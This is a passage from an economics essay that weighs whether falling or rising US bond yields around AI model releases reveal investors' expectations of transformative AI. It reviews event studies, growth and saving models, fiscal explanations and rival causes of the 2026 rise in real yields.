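GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying Treasury bonds. With so few dates, one such coincidence could strongly affect the result. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated their analysis without each date in turn, and then without every possible pair and trio. Removing any one date barely changed the size of the fall in yields around the 17 encouraging releases. Removing two or three never turned the fall into a rise, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

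They also estimated each year separately, counting the launch of ChatGPT with 2023. Yields fell around encouraging releases in all three periods, including 2025, when there was also tariff news. That is reassuring, though 2024 had only three encouraging releases. The results for disappointing releases varied much more from year to year.

To account for other news, the researchers added three measures to the regression: how far economic data differed from forecasts, how volatile investors expected the stock market to be, and how optimistic news articles were about the economy. The fall in yields around encouraging releases remained significant at longer maturities. The researchers also considered whether companies might release models around events that regularly move bond yields. They drew random dates from those of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, retail sales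 figures, Treasury auctions or technology conferences, instead of from the whole year. The fall at long maturities was unusual compared with yield changes around each type of event. But none of these checks could detect the effect of a one-off event, such as a political announcement, that happened to come near several releases.

Early leaks are harder to deal with. If some investors learned about a model before the window opened, the study would miss part of their reaction and underestimate the effect. The longer window reduces this problem. But yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the release, while METR saw GPT-4.5 only one week early. On a prediction market that Björkegren cites, the odds that GPT-5 would be released that week began to rise only four days ahead, although rumours about its quality had circulated for months. An early fall in yields could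 therefore be a response to leaks or have a cause unrelated to AI, and neither study includes a check that can distinguish the two.

Investors may also react late. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell a week later, which commentators blamed on R1. Google and OpenAI released models on 30 and 31 January, so the windows around those releases include the reaction to R1.

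Share prices generally add little support. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the release was encouraging or disappointing. If investors had learned a great deal about the future of AI from the releases, one might expect Nvidia's share price to have reacted, since many AI companies use its chips. But share prices are much more volatile than bond yields, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

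The results depend on which companies are included. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around encouraging releases and changed little around disappointing ones, but the fall was less significant. This is consistent with Björkegren's finding that open-weight models push yields up. The evidence is therefore much weaker for AI releases in general than for closed models from four American companies.

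Testing a method on later events is the best protection against choosing it to fit the data. Seven of the 30 dates came after Andrews and Farboodi published the first version of their paper on 14 July 2025. They report results for 2025 as a whole but not for those seven dates alone, and their time-shift test excludes all seven.

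## Why good news about AI could lower bond yields

Economists have proposed several ways in which faster AI progress could make government bonds more valuable. So even if yields do fall when AI companies release new models, investors have not necessarily become more pessimistic about growth. If one of these effects is strong enough, yields could be low even though investors expect transformative AI soon.

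### When bond buyers miss the boom

The Ramsey rule concerns the consumption of people who trade bonds, which can grow more slowly than the whole economy's. This happens in Maresca's 2026 model because AI automates most human labour and the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate then falls to near zero and the equity premium passes 20%, even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year.

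Andrews and Farboodi explain that the households that set the price of safe bonds may not share in these gains, and their labour may also lose value. Their consumption can then shrink while total consumption grows.

Suppose workers, who buy the bonds, and shareholders each start with half of total consumption, with ρ = 1% and γ = 2. If total consumption grows by 11% a year and everyone shares equally in the growth, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 23%. If the workers' consumption instead falls by 0.5% a year, the rate is zero. For total consumption to still grow by 11%, the shareholders' consumption has to grow by 22.5% in the first year, and after ten years the workers' share of the total is down to 17%. The rate is also zero if workers expect steady consumption but with a yearly chance of about one in 300 that it will halve.

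However, these shareholders would want to borrow heavily at a rate of zero. Someone who is sure that her consumption will grow by 22.5% a year would pay up to 46% interest to have some of it sooner. If shareholders could borrow freely, they would sell bonds to the workers until the rate was far above zero, so something must stop them. Lenders might refuse to lend that much. Or shareholders might hold back because they could lose a large part of their wealth, and an equity premium above 20% does suggest that investors in Maresca's model find shares very risky. But with γ = 2, risk alone would make a shareholder who expects growth of 22.5% accept a safe rate of zero only if σ were about 48%, nearly thirty times the figure Barro gives for American consumption.

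Actual Treasury buyers don't fit neatly into either group. Jansen, Li and Schmid (2024), in *Granular Treasury Demand with Arbitrageurs*, estimate demand for Treasuries at each maturity from different kinds of investor and the Federal Reserve. Central banks buy bonds for reasons unrelated to the risk of losing a job to AI, and a pension fund may buy thirty-year bonds simply to match the pensions it owes. It is therefore unclear how much wage earners' fears affect long-term yields.

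In Maresca's model, the boom still raises the return on capital. The safe rate is near zero and the equity premium is above 20%, so shares are expected to return more than 20% a year. But nobody can look up the expected return on shares as they can a bond yield.

According to the abstract, the effect on yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. In such an economy, a low yield would give almost no information about when investors expect AI to arrive. This problem affects only the growth part of the 2023 argument. Extinction would make bonds worthless to both workers and shareholders, so fear of it would still raise yields. A boom would also raise yields if the workers who buy bonds shared in it, for example through government transfers.

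### A race for wealth before AI arrives

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It also assumes that AI replaces human workers and that richer people gain more. But in its model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the AI exists, compared with about 3% if wealth doesn't affect who gains.

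In this model, AI takes over all human labour on the day it is invented, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on the day AI is invented. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the AI labour. Households don't know when AI will be invented, but they assign a probability to each year based on forecasts from Ajeya Cotra or Metaculus.

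Everyone therefore tries to accumulate capital before the invention. Because all households are identical, they all save the same extra amount and nobody ends up with more than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since households would all be better off if they agreed to consume more.

More saving normally lowers interest rates. Here it lowers what capital earns in production, but the interest rate on bonds still rises because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Suppose capital earns 2% a year and owning it for another year also brings a claim on future AI labour worth 10%. Nobody would hold a bond that paid much less than 12%. If bonds counted as much as capital, the gap between the bond rate and what capital earns in production would disappear, and the rush to save would push interest rates down.

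Two assumptions therefore do most to reverse the result. In the 2025 model the bond buyer is an average household that shares fully in the boom, whereas in the 2026 model she largely misses it. The models also differ in what people can do about the danger of missing out. A worker who fears losing her wages to AI could buy shares in the hope of joining the winners, or she could put money into safe bonds to live on. If only capital secures a place among the winners, bonds become less attractive and their yields rise. If most of the gains are out of her reach, safe bonds become more attractive. (In Chen's model, where AI shares offer partial protection, the same fear makes both AI shares and safe bonds more expensive.)

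The 2025 model would make the 2023 argument stronger. Under the Ramsey rule, a one-year yield does not change until growth is about to jump, but a race for wealth would raise that yield years in advance. Real short-term rates are far below 10%, so either most savers do not share the forecasts Maresca used, or they do not expect their wealth to determine how much of the AI they control. Maresca thinks the average household probably expects economic life to go on much as before.

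### More saving by the rich

Yields could also fall if the gains from AI went to people who save most of what they receive. Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies finding that wealthy households consume a smaller share of their income or wealth than others do. Caballero (2026) bases a model of an AI boom on this pattern in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*.

In the model, workers own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists own all the capital, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. With γ = 1, this adds a term to the Ramsey rule:

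r = ρ + g − θc.

Here g and c are the growth and level of the capitalists' consumption, and θ measures how much they care about being wealthy. Under the ordinary rule only growth matters, but here the interest rate also falls as capitalists become richer. Once the economy has stopped growing, the rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is their wealth. If ρ = 4% and θW = 1, the interest rate is 2%. If their wealth then triples, it falls to 1%.

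AI makes capitalists richer because it does work that people used to do, and the income goes to its owners. Normally, each new machine also adds less than the last because there are not enough workers to operate it, but AI postpones this by providing more labour along with the machines. The economy can therefore settle into a state with little capital and little AI, or one with a great deal of both. In the second state, the interest rate is lower and wages are higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. If capitalists didn't care about wealth for its own sake, the economy could settle into only one state.

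An economy that starts with little capital cannot reach the richer state if investors value capital correctly. Investors must first be too optimistic, expecting AI capital to earn more than it will and bidding up its price, which encourages companies to build more. Their optimism fades as the evidence comes in, quickly at first and then more slowly. If they begin by overestimating the return by 4 percentage points and halve that error in five years, they still overestimate it by 1 point after fifteen years. If companies have built enough by the time the optimism fades, the economy stays rich. Otherwise it returns to where it began.

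Andrews and Farboodi describe this as a model in which capital gains from AI increase saving and lower interest rates. In the July 2026 version, however, the interest rate rises during the boom, because capitalists have to postpone consumption to fund investment, and is lower only afterward.

The effect on a bond then depends on its maturity. Suppose investors expect short-term real rates to rise from 2% to 4% during a ten-year boom, then fall to 1% and stay there. Ignoring term premiums, the ten-year yield rises to 4%, but the thirty-year yield remains at 2%, because ten years at 4% and twenty years at 1% average 2%. Someone looking only at thirty-year bonds would miss the expected boom, which would be obvious from the ten-year yield.

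Caballero thinks the event-study results are consistent with his model because a new AI release is news of a richer final state with lower interest rates. The maturities don't fit this well. Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the releases that moved forecasts of advanced AI earlier, but a coming boom should raise yields at those maturities. The model could still be right if investors believe the boom is nearly over, or if a new release changes only what they expect after the boom.

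The size of the saving effect is also uncertain. Caballero's figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. Once the model's economy has settled, the interest rate always lies between zero and ρ, so the desire for wealth can lower it by at most ρ. The model has no permanent growth, so it cannot show whether saving by the rich would offset growth of 30% a year. It also has no separate safe bond, so it cannot explain why investors might prefer Treasury bonds to shares.

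The usual reason to expect good news about technology to raise interest rates is that companies expecting higher profits want to invest more and compete for the money to do it. Andrews and Farboodi mention one exception, from the work of Raj Chetty. If a project is risky and cannot be undone, good news may lead a company to wait and learn more, which reduces the demand for funds. AI companies do not seem to be waiting, judging by the huge investments in data centres and power that Caballero cites. His model therefore gives little reason to doubt that a boom in the next few years would raise ten-year yields, but more reason to doubt that it would raise thirty-year yields.

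### Government debt as a bet on growth

The explanations so far treat Treasury bonds as safe. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that their safety depends on economic growth. The government ultimately repays its debt out of primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. If AI speeds up growth, future surpluses should be larger, making the bonds safer, so investors should accept a lower yield.

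Their evidence comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. The CBO estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue. Mandatory spending (spending set by existing laws, such as pensions) would fall by only $43 billion, or about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. These two changes alone would add $529 billion to the deficit over the decade, but the CBO's estimate is $388 billion, probably because it also expects slower growth to reduce interest rates and so the cost of the debt. Faster growth should have roughly the opposite effects.

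Tax revenue responds strongly to growth because the income thresholds for higher tax rates rise with prices but not with real wages. When real wages grow, more income falls under those higher rates. Most spending has no such link to growth. The cost of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, depends largely on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets spending on many other programmes each year.

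Social Security pensions respond slowly to faster wage growth. A new pension depends on past wages, but once it starts it rises only with prices, so faster wage growth raises pensions only for people who have not yet retired. Lustig, Kung and Paron assume that the share of pensioners affected after t years is 1 − e^(−t/18), which is 43% after ten years and 81% after thirty.

They then estimate what the future surpluses are worth today. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth raises the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of its market value of $32.1 trillion. An extra 0.5 points raises it by $6.5 trillion, and in that case the debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

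Their April 2026 post gives two inconsistent figures for how much the additional 0.1 points would lower yields, about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. If the payments on the debt are on average six years away, a 4% rise in its price lowers yields by about 70 basis points, so the smaller figure is more plausible. The post also gives two values for how strongly revenue responds to growth. If GDP were 10% higher, revenue would be 10.7% higher using the first value and 15.3% higher using the second.

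The main attraction of the fiscal explanation is that it requires only small changes in beliefs. The post reports that yields fell by an average of 9 basis points over the fifteen days around a release. If yields fall 70 basis points for each extra 0.1 percentage points of expected growth, investors would need to expect only 0.013 points more growth to explain that fall. Thirty such releases would add 0.4 points. By contrast, Andrews and Farboodi found that, on the simplest reading of their results, investors would have had to cut expected growth by 1.47 points.

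### Why bondholders might not gain

Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes distant surpluses worth less today. When Lustig, Kung and Paron let real rates eventually rise by about as much as growth, as the Ramsey rule predicts for γ = 1, the gain halves. The last column of the table shows what would happen if rates rose by twice as much, as they would with γ = 2. It is a straight-line extrapolation from the other two columns, so it is only a rough guide. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

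| Additional growth per year | Real rates unchanged | Real rates rise as much as growth | Real rates rise twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | +2.5 | +1.3 | about +0.1 |
| 0.5 points | +13.3 | +6.5 | about −0.3 |

With γ = 2, then, the gain to bondholders more or less disappears.

The calculation also relies heavily on the distant future. The CBO forecasts deficits for the next thirty years, with a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so the whole value of the debt comes from surpluses after 2055. Lustig, Kung and Paron assume that these surpluses are worth $44.6 trillion today, because that makes the total equal the debt's market value. This is reasonable for estimating how the value would change with growth, but it means assuming that some future government will bring the deficit under control.

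A more basic problem is that a bond never pays more than the promised amount. If investors already expect full repayment, better public finances benefit taxpayers rather than bondholders. Bondholders gain only to the extent that yields already include compensation for default, inflation or other fiscal risks. A gain of $6.5 trillion is 20% of the debt's value and, on the same six-year basis, would lower yields by about 3 percentage points, which is more than the entire thirty-year real yield of March 2026.

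The post also estimates that one additional percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, which cannot be a forecast of bond prices. A six-year bond yielding 4.5% costs about $77 for each $100 it will pay, so its price can rise by only 30% before the yield reaches zero. Lower inflation could make the $100 worth more, but owners of TIPS wouldn't benefit from that.

The same limit also casts doubt on their claim that greater uncertainty about AI makes Treasury bonds more valuable. In their calculation, the debt gains more from an extra point of growth than it loses from one point less, as an option would. PIMCO also describes bondholders as having a position in AI with option-like payoffs. But a bond cannot pay more than the government promised, so most of any very large gain would go to taxpayers, while bondholders could still suffer if growth disappointed. Greater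 uncertainty about the public finances should then make bonds less valuable.

### Who would get the tax revenue

Congress could also give the extra revenue away. Lustig, Kung and Paron acknowledge this risk and point to the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which helped use up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. Linking tax brackets to wages instead of prices would also remove much of the effect.

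Even under present law, the revenue depends on who earns the additional income. Individual income taxes provide 52% of federal revenue this fiscal year and corporate taxes only about 6%, according to Fortune (2026). Because the United States generally taxes wages more heavily than profits and capital gains, the average tax rate could fall if AI moved income from workers to owners. The fiscal explanation is strongest if AI raises wages, whereas Maresca's 2026 model works only if most of the gains go to people other than bond buyers. Both effects could occur at once, but each would weaken the other.

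Most estimates still suggest that AI would improve the public finances, though not enough to repair them. Reason (2026) reports that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would bring in $143 billion in 2028, rising to $834 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a favourable scenario in which productivity grows faster and the economy stays at full employment. In that scenario, the 2035 deficit is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, and debt stays at about 100% of GDP.

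*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a wider range of scenarios, including one in which millions of people lose their jobs and the gains go to a wealthy few. In every scenario, the debt after three decades is lower than it would be without AI, by 39 to 49% of GDP. But it still rises sharply, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out.

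An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would raise the deficit to 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, because it would also raise interest rates and the cost of health care. The interest effect is serious because debt is about as large as GDP, so each additional percentage point of interest eventually costs the government about 1% of GDP a year. If this pessimistic estimate were right, good news about AI would make Treasury bonds riskier, and the fiscal explanation would predict a rise in yields.

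### Evidence from default insurance and corporate bonds

If AI releases made US government debt safer, credit default swaps on that debt, which pay out if the government defaults, should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of five-year swaps mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. Longer swaps might have behaved differently, but five-year Treasury yields also fell around the releases, so if lower default risk was the reason, it should have shown up in five-year swap prices.

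They also looked at corporate bonds. If AI news made the government safer but did little for companies, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around encouraging releases. Instead, corporate yields fell much as Treasury yields did, and the gap narrowed slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The gap did widen around disappointing releases.

These results are evidence against the idea that investors changed their minds about an outright default, but weaker evidence against the fiscal explanation as a whole. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) describes research on days when investors learned about future US deficits. Bad news raised yields by increasing term premiums and expected inflation. It also reduced the convenience yield, the return investors give up for the safety and liquidity of Treasury bonds. But it had no systematic effect on default swaps.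 If the swaps don't respond even to news about the deficit, we can't conclude much from their failure to respond to AI.

One reason may be that investors expect a government in trouble to let inflation erode its debt rather than default. Default swaps also capture only part of a Treasury yield. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty* reports that Viral Acharya and Toomas Laarits divide the yield into a risk-free rate, a credit spread and a convenience yield. Only the credit spread should correspond to the price of a default swap.

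The comparison with corporate bonds is not a strong test either. Lustig, Kung and Paron expect, from the earlier research on deficits, that about 39% of a fall in Treasury yields would come from lower expected inflation, 44% from a lower term premium and 17% from a higher convenience yield. Lower expected inflation and a lower term premium would also reduce corporate yields, so only the convenience yield would widen the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. If Treasury yields fell by 10 basis points, the gap would widen by less than 2. Andrews and Farboodi themselves warn that AI news could change companies' default risk, which could easily hide such a small effect.

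Other evidence is mixed. PIMCO estimates that lower term premiums account for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases, close to the 44% that Lustig, Kung and Paron expect. But term premiums could also fall because workers worried about AI want safe savings. If good news about AI reassured investors about the public finances, breakeven inflation should fall mainly around encouraging releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it fell at all maturities around disappointing releases and only at long maturities around encouraging ones. The large falls in short-term TIPS yields are also hard to explain this way, since investors have little reason to worry about whether the government can pay its debts over the next two years.

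### How large a boom could stay hidden

Suppose the ten-year real yield includes one percentage point of compensation for fiscal risk. If AI removed that risk completely and also raised expected growth by one point, the two effects would cancel with γ = 1 and the yield would not change. Lower fiscal risk could therefore hide a moderate boom, which was already difficult to detect, but not growth of 30%. If investors were certain that growth would immediately jump from 2% to 30%, the yield would still rise by 27 points, compared with 28 without the fiscal effect. Lower fiscal risk also could not hide a serious fear of extinction, because healthy public finances don't benefit a bondholder who dies before being repaid.

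Maresca's 2026 model is a stronger objection to the 2023 argument because it has no such ceiling. Total consumption could grow at any speed without raising yields, as long as the people who price bonds expected to miss the gains and the people who expected to receive them could not, or would not, borrow much more. For a thirty-year yield to stay low, investors would have to expect this to last for most of the thirty years. Yields would rise if investors expected taxes and transfers to give them even a modest share of explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year multiplies total consumption by 1.3^10, or nearly 14, in a decade. If workers' share of the total fell from half to a quarter over that decade, they would still consume nearly seven times as much as before. That is growth of about 21% a year, which with ρ = 1% and γ = 1 puts the ten-year real yield above 20%.

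## The rise in real yields in 2026 and its rival explanations

Real yields rose a good deal in 2026, though they are still far below 20%. In January the US government sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 1.940%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). The yield reached 2.903% at the 19 November auction. That was the highest at any ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

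| | Ten-year TIPS | Thirty-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Auctions of January and February 2026 | 1.94% | 2.47% |
| 31 March 2026 | | 2.75% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% (monthly average) | 2.97% (auction) |
| October 2026 | 2.78% (monthly average) | |
| Auction of 19 November 2026 | 2.90% | |

The monthly averages come from FRED's official series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The February thirty-year yield comes from the U.S. Treasury, the March yield from Halperin's interview, and the August yield from Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The first row shows yields a few days before Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay on low interest rates. The ten-year yield has since risen by 1.3 percentage points, with about three-quarters of that rise during 2026.

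Auction records can mislead because auctions are rare. The August yield was the highest at a thirty-year auction since October 2001. But Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that thirty-year yields in everyday trading were near an 18-year high, so they were about as high during the 2008 financial crisis, when the TIPS liquidity premium peaked.

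Higher expected inflation doesn't explain the rise. On the day of the November auction, ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.05%, so breakeven inflation was 2.15%, the lowest at a ten-year TIPS auction since January 2021. Real yields therefore rose by more than ordinary yields between the January and November auctions. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) similarly found in September that the real yield accounted for most of the increase in ten-year yields since late February.

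The low breakeven rate is a little suspicious, though, because consumer prices had risen by 3.8% over the year to October. Investors may trust the Federal Reserve to bring inflation down, but TIPS may also have again become harder to sell. If investors actually required 2.4% to compensate for inflation, about a quarter of a percentage point of the November yield would be a liquidity premium.

### Borrowing to build data centres

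A boom in AI investment can raise interest rates even if nobody believes in transformative AI. The Ramsey rule describes how much people want to save, but interest rates also depend on how much companies want to borrow. When companies want to borrow more to invest, rates rise until savers lend more or other borrowers drop out.

Suppose AI companies want an extra $300 billion a year. Suppose also that a one-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate would lead people to save $200 billion more and other borrowers, such as home builders, to invest $400 billion less. The rate then has to rise by half a point. This brings in $100 billion of new saving and frees $200 billion that would have gone into houses and other projects.

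To justify borrowing for data centres, companies only have to expect the centres to earn more than the loans cost. They might build them just to keep customers from moving to a rival, and the lenders don't need an opinion about AI. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that this demand for capital was probably raising interest rates already. He sees it as complementing the 2023 argument, since both effects raise rates. But it makes high yields harder to interpret, because yields can also rise when companies are building for a moderately useful technology.

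Large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, Robertson reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the new corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" (Ma 2026, *AI hyperscalers are ‘reverse crowding’ the Treasury*). If he is right, AI companies won't borrow much less when rates rise, so savers and other borrowers have to do nearly all the adjusting, as in the example.

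The market analyst Ed Yardeni argues that these bonds have pushed up Treasury yields directly. A large supply of new corporate bonds would normally widen the gap between corporate and Treasury yields, but the gap has barely changed, and Treasury yields have risen instead. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* cites his finding that private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of American corporate bonds in twelve months, compared with $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds.

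The unchanged gap is weak evidence, because anything that raised both yields equally, such as tighter monetary policy, would also leave it unchanged. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that the gap has been widening for many of the large AI companies since autumn 2025. Investors who see these companies' bonds as riskier are less likely to treat them as a substitute for Treasury bonds. But AI companies borrow at fixed rates for long periods, whereas banks usually convert their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt. AI bonds therefore leave investors with more of the risk that rates will rise, and investors may want a higher term premium for bearing it.

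The extra borrowing looks too small to explain a rise of one percentage point. American companies with good credit ratings sold $1.36 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. At that pace, the increase over a full year would be about $500 billion, or roughly 1.5% of GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch cite estimates of how much long-term real rates rise when investors learn that the government will borrow an additional 1% of GDP a year. An influential study by Thomas Laubach found a rise of about 25 basis points, while a more recent survey of the research gives 1 to 6. If corporate bonds have the same effect, the extra borrowing accounts for at most 40 basis points and perhaps fewer than 10.

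This calculation is rough. Some of the new bonds replace old ones, and many of the companies have nothing to do with AI, so the $500 billion figure is too high in those respects. But it leaves out private loans and the cash that technology companies used to keep in financial markets and now spend on data centres.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Spending on data centres has soared, but total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018 because less has gone into housing and some other construction. Alisdair McKay, an economist there, notes that a country with a great new opportunity should invest more overall.

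How much this matters depends on why housing investment fell. In the example above, AI companies invest $300 billion more, total investment grows by only $100 billion, and the interest rate still rises by half a point. If AI companies outbid home builders for money and construction workers, we should expect total investment to change little even as rates rise. But if housing fell because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, AI investment may have filled the gap without pushing rates up. The Minneapolis Fed mentions both causes but doesn't say how much each contributed.

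The Ramsey rule ties interest rates to growth in consumption. The economist Cristina Arellano points out that the technology sector produces about 15% of US output but only 7% of what Americans consume, so its growth raises consumption, and hence the natural rate of interest, by less than the output figures imply. She still expects AI to raise the natural rate in the short and medium run.

A boom also has to last long enough to affect long-term bonds much. If it adds one percentage point to short-term real rates for three years and then ends, the ten-year yield rises by 0.3 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.1. The boom may also bring about its own end. Matt King, the founder of the research firm Satori Insights, told Robertson that he expects real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that has been driving them up.

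### Deficits and fiscal risk

The US government borrows far more than the AI companies. Its deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6% of GDP, and it owes $40 trillion. This borrowing can raise yields because the government competes with other borrowers for savings, as AI companies do, and because investors may want compensation for the risk that it will not repay them in full.

Competition for savings again looks too small to explain the rise. By Laubach's estimate, investors would have to expect annual deficits to be larger by four percentage points of GDP for real yields to rise by one point, and by newer estimates the increase would have to be far larger. A deficit of 6% of GDP is not close to four points larger than those of recent years.

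A risk premium could grow faster, because investors can lose confidence in a government without any change in that year's deficit. The economist Robin Brooks thinks investors now demand one because public debt is growing out of control. Past estimates may be a poor guide, since they come mostly from years when the debt was smaller.

But fear of a debt crisis should also affect breakeven inflation, since investors may expect a troubled government to let inflation erode its debt. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, ordinary ten-year yields rose by 65 basis points in the days around budget news between 2020 and September 2025, while ten-year TIPS yields rose by only about 26, so breakeven inflation rose by about 39. In 2026, however, real yields rose while breakeven inflation fell. Investors who fear default or want more compensation for holding long bonds could have caused this, but investors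 who expect the government to inflate its debt away could not, unless the TIPS market was badly distorted.

In August, the day before the thirty-year auction, the Treasury announced that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and borrow more at short maturities instead. Enna reports that thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points. The supply of long bonds clearly matters, but this fall was less than a tenth of the ten-year yield's increase in 2026.

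### The sell-off of November

AI shares fell sharply in the week of the November midterm elections, when investors began to worry about tighter regulation of data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats this as a natural experiment. He argues that if AI investment had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen along with the shares.

Two-year and ten-year Treasury yields fell that week, but the "10y10y forward" yield, the rate investors can lock in today for a ten-year loan that starts in ten years, did not. Brooks concludes that fiscal risk, rather than AI, is responsible for the rise in long-term yields.

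Brooks adds a test using employment data. On 6 November the government reported 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, somewhat more than usual for a surprise of that size. He reasons that if growth depended heavily on AI, investors who had just become gloomier about AI would have reacted less to good news about jobs.

The forward yield was a poor test of the effect of data-centre borrowing because it covers roughly 2036 to 2046. A building boom that ends around 2030 should raise yields on bonds that mature before or soon after then, but have little effect on rates a decade later. The ten-year yield is more relevant, and it fell. The forward yield is more informative about whether investors expect AI to bring faster growth in the 2030s and 2040s. But regulation that delayed AI by a few years might move some of the growth from the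 first decade into the second, which would lower the ten-year yield and raise the forward yield.

The expected effect was also small. Suppose AI investment had added 50 basis points to the ten-year yield, and the sell-off reflected a belief that companies would build a tenth less. The yield should then have fallen by 5 basis points, a change that one employment report can reverse. And the sell-off followed an election, which could have changed what investors expected of both future deficits and AI regulation. If both expectations changed in the same week, their effects on the yield are hard to separate.

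Brooks has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the sell-off. He measures how far companies' investment exceeds their own saving, a gap that should include AI companies' borrowing. This gap is far smaller than it was in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is unusually large. This is good evidence that government deficits affect the level of yields more than AI companies' borrowing does. It is less clear that deficits explain the rise in yields in 2026, because the deficit was already large in January, when the ten-year real yield was below 2%.

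### Inflation, the Federal Reserve and other countries

Monetary policy is probably part of the explanation. With inflation well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, investors in November expected the Fed to raise its interest rate on 9 December. If they raised their forecast of short-term real rates by two percentage points for the next three years, the ten-year real yield would rise by 0.6 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.2.

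A few years of tight money don't explain the first part of the year very well. They should have raised the ten-year yield about three times as much as the thirty-year yield. Between the winter auctions and August, however, the ten-year yield rose by nearly half a percentage point and the thirty-year yield by exactly half a point. Something must also have raised the rates investors expected in later decades, or the premium they required for holding long bonds.

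Real yields have risen in other countries too. In August, ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) finds that professional forecasters and a Federal Reserve model both point to a higher normal real rate across advanced economies.

This counts against explanations that concern only the United States, such as a loss of confidence in Congress. It is consistent with an AI explanation, because investors can move money between countries, so heavy borrowing by American companies should raise yields abroad too. It is also consistent with an explanation based on deficits in general, because many governments are borrowing heavily. One bond manager told Robertson that in Europe, defence, energy security and infrastructure were more important than AI spending.

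### Has the natural rate risen?

Several forecasters think that AI has raised, or soon will raise, the natural rate. According to a Reuters column in May, the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, expects a successful AI boom to raise it by increasing investment relative to saving, and Barclays has reached a similar conclusion. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says that households may also save less if they expect AI to raise their wages. This is consumption smoothing again, but with an ordinary increase in productivity instead of 30% growth.

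Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether such explanations fit the earlier part of the rise, up to September 2025. They added up the changes in their four estimates of the natural rate within three-day windows around 52 items of budget news, 26 AI release dates and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Budget news accounted for 23 basis points of the average rise of 116, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates fell by 28 basis points around AI releases and by 23 around Federal Reserve meetings. The other days therefore account for more than the whole increase, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

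The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of that increase. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. But the data end before the borrowing boom of 2026, and three-day windows would miss any change in beliefs that spread slowly through company reports and rumours. The study is good evidence that real yields can rise by a percentage point for reasons economists cannot identify, so it is risky to attribute the latest rise to AI simply because AI has been in the news.

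### How much could reflect belief in transformative AI?

Suppose that investors became more worried about extinction or more hopeful of abundance, and that this explains the entire rise in the ten-year yield from January to November, 0.96 percentage points. The chance p of either outcome within ten years can raise the yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T. With T = 10, this gives

p = 1 − e^(−0.096) ≈ 9%.

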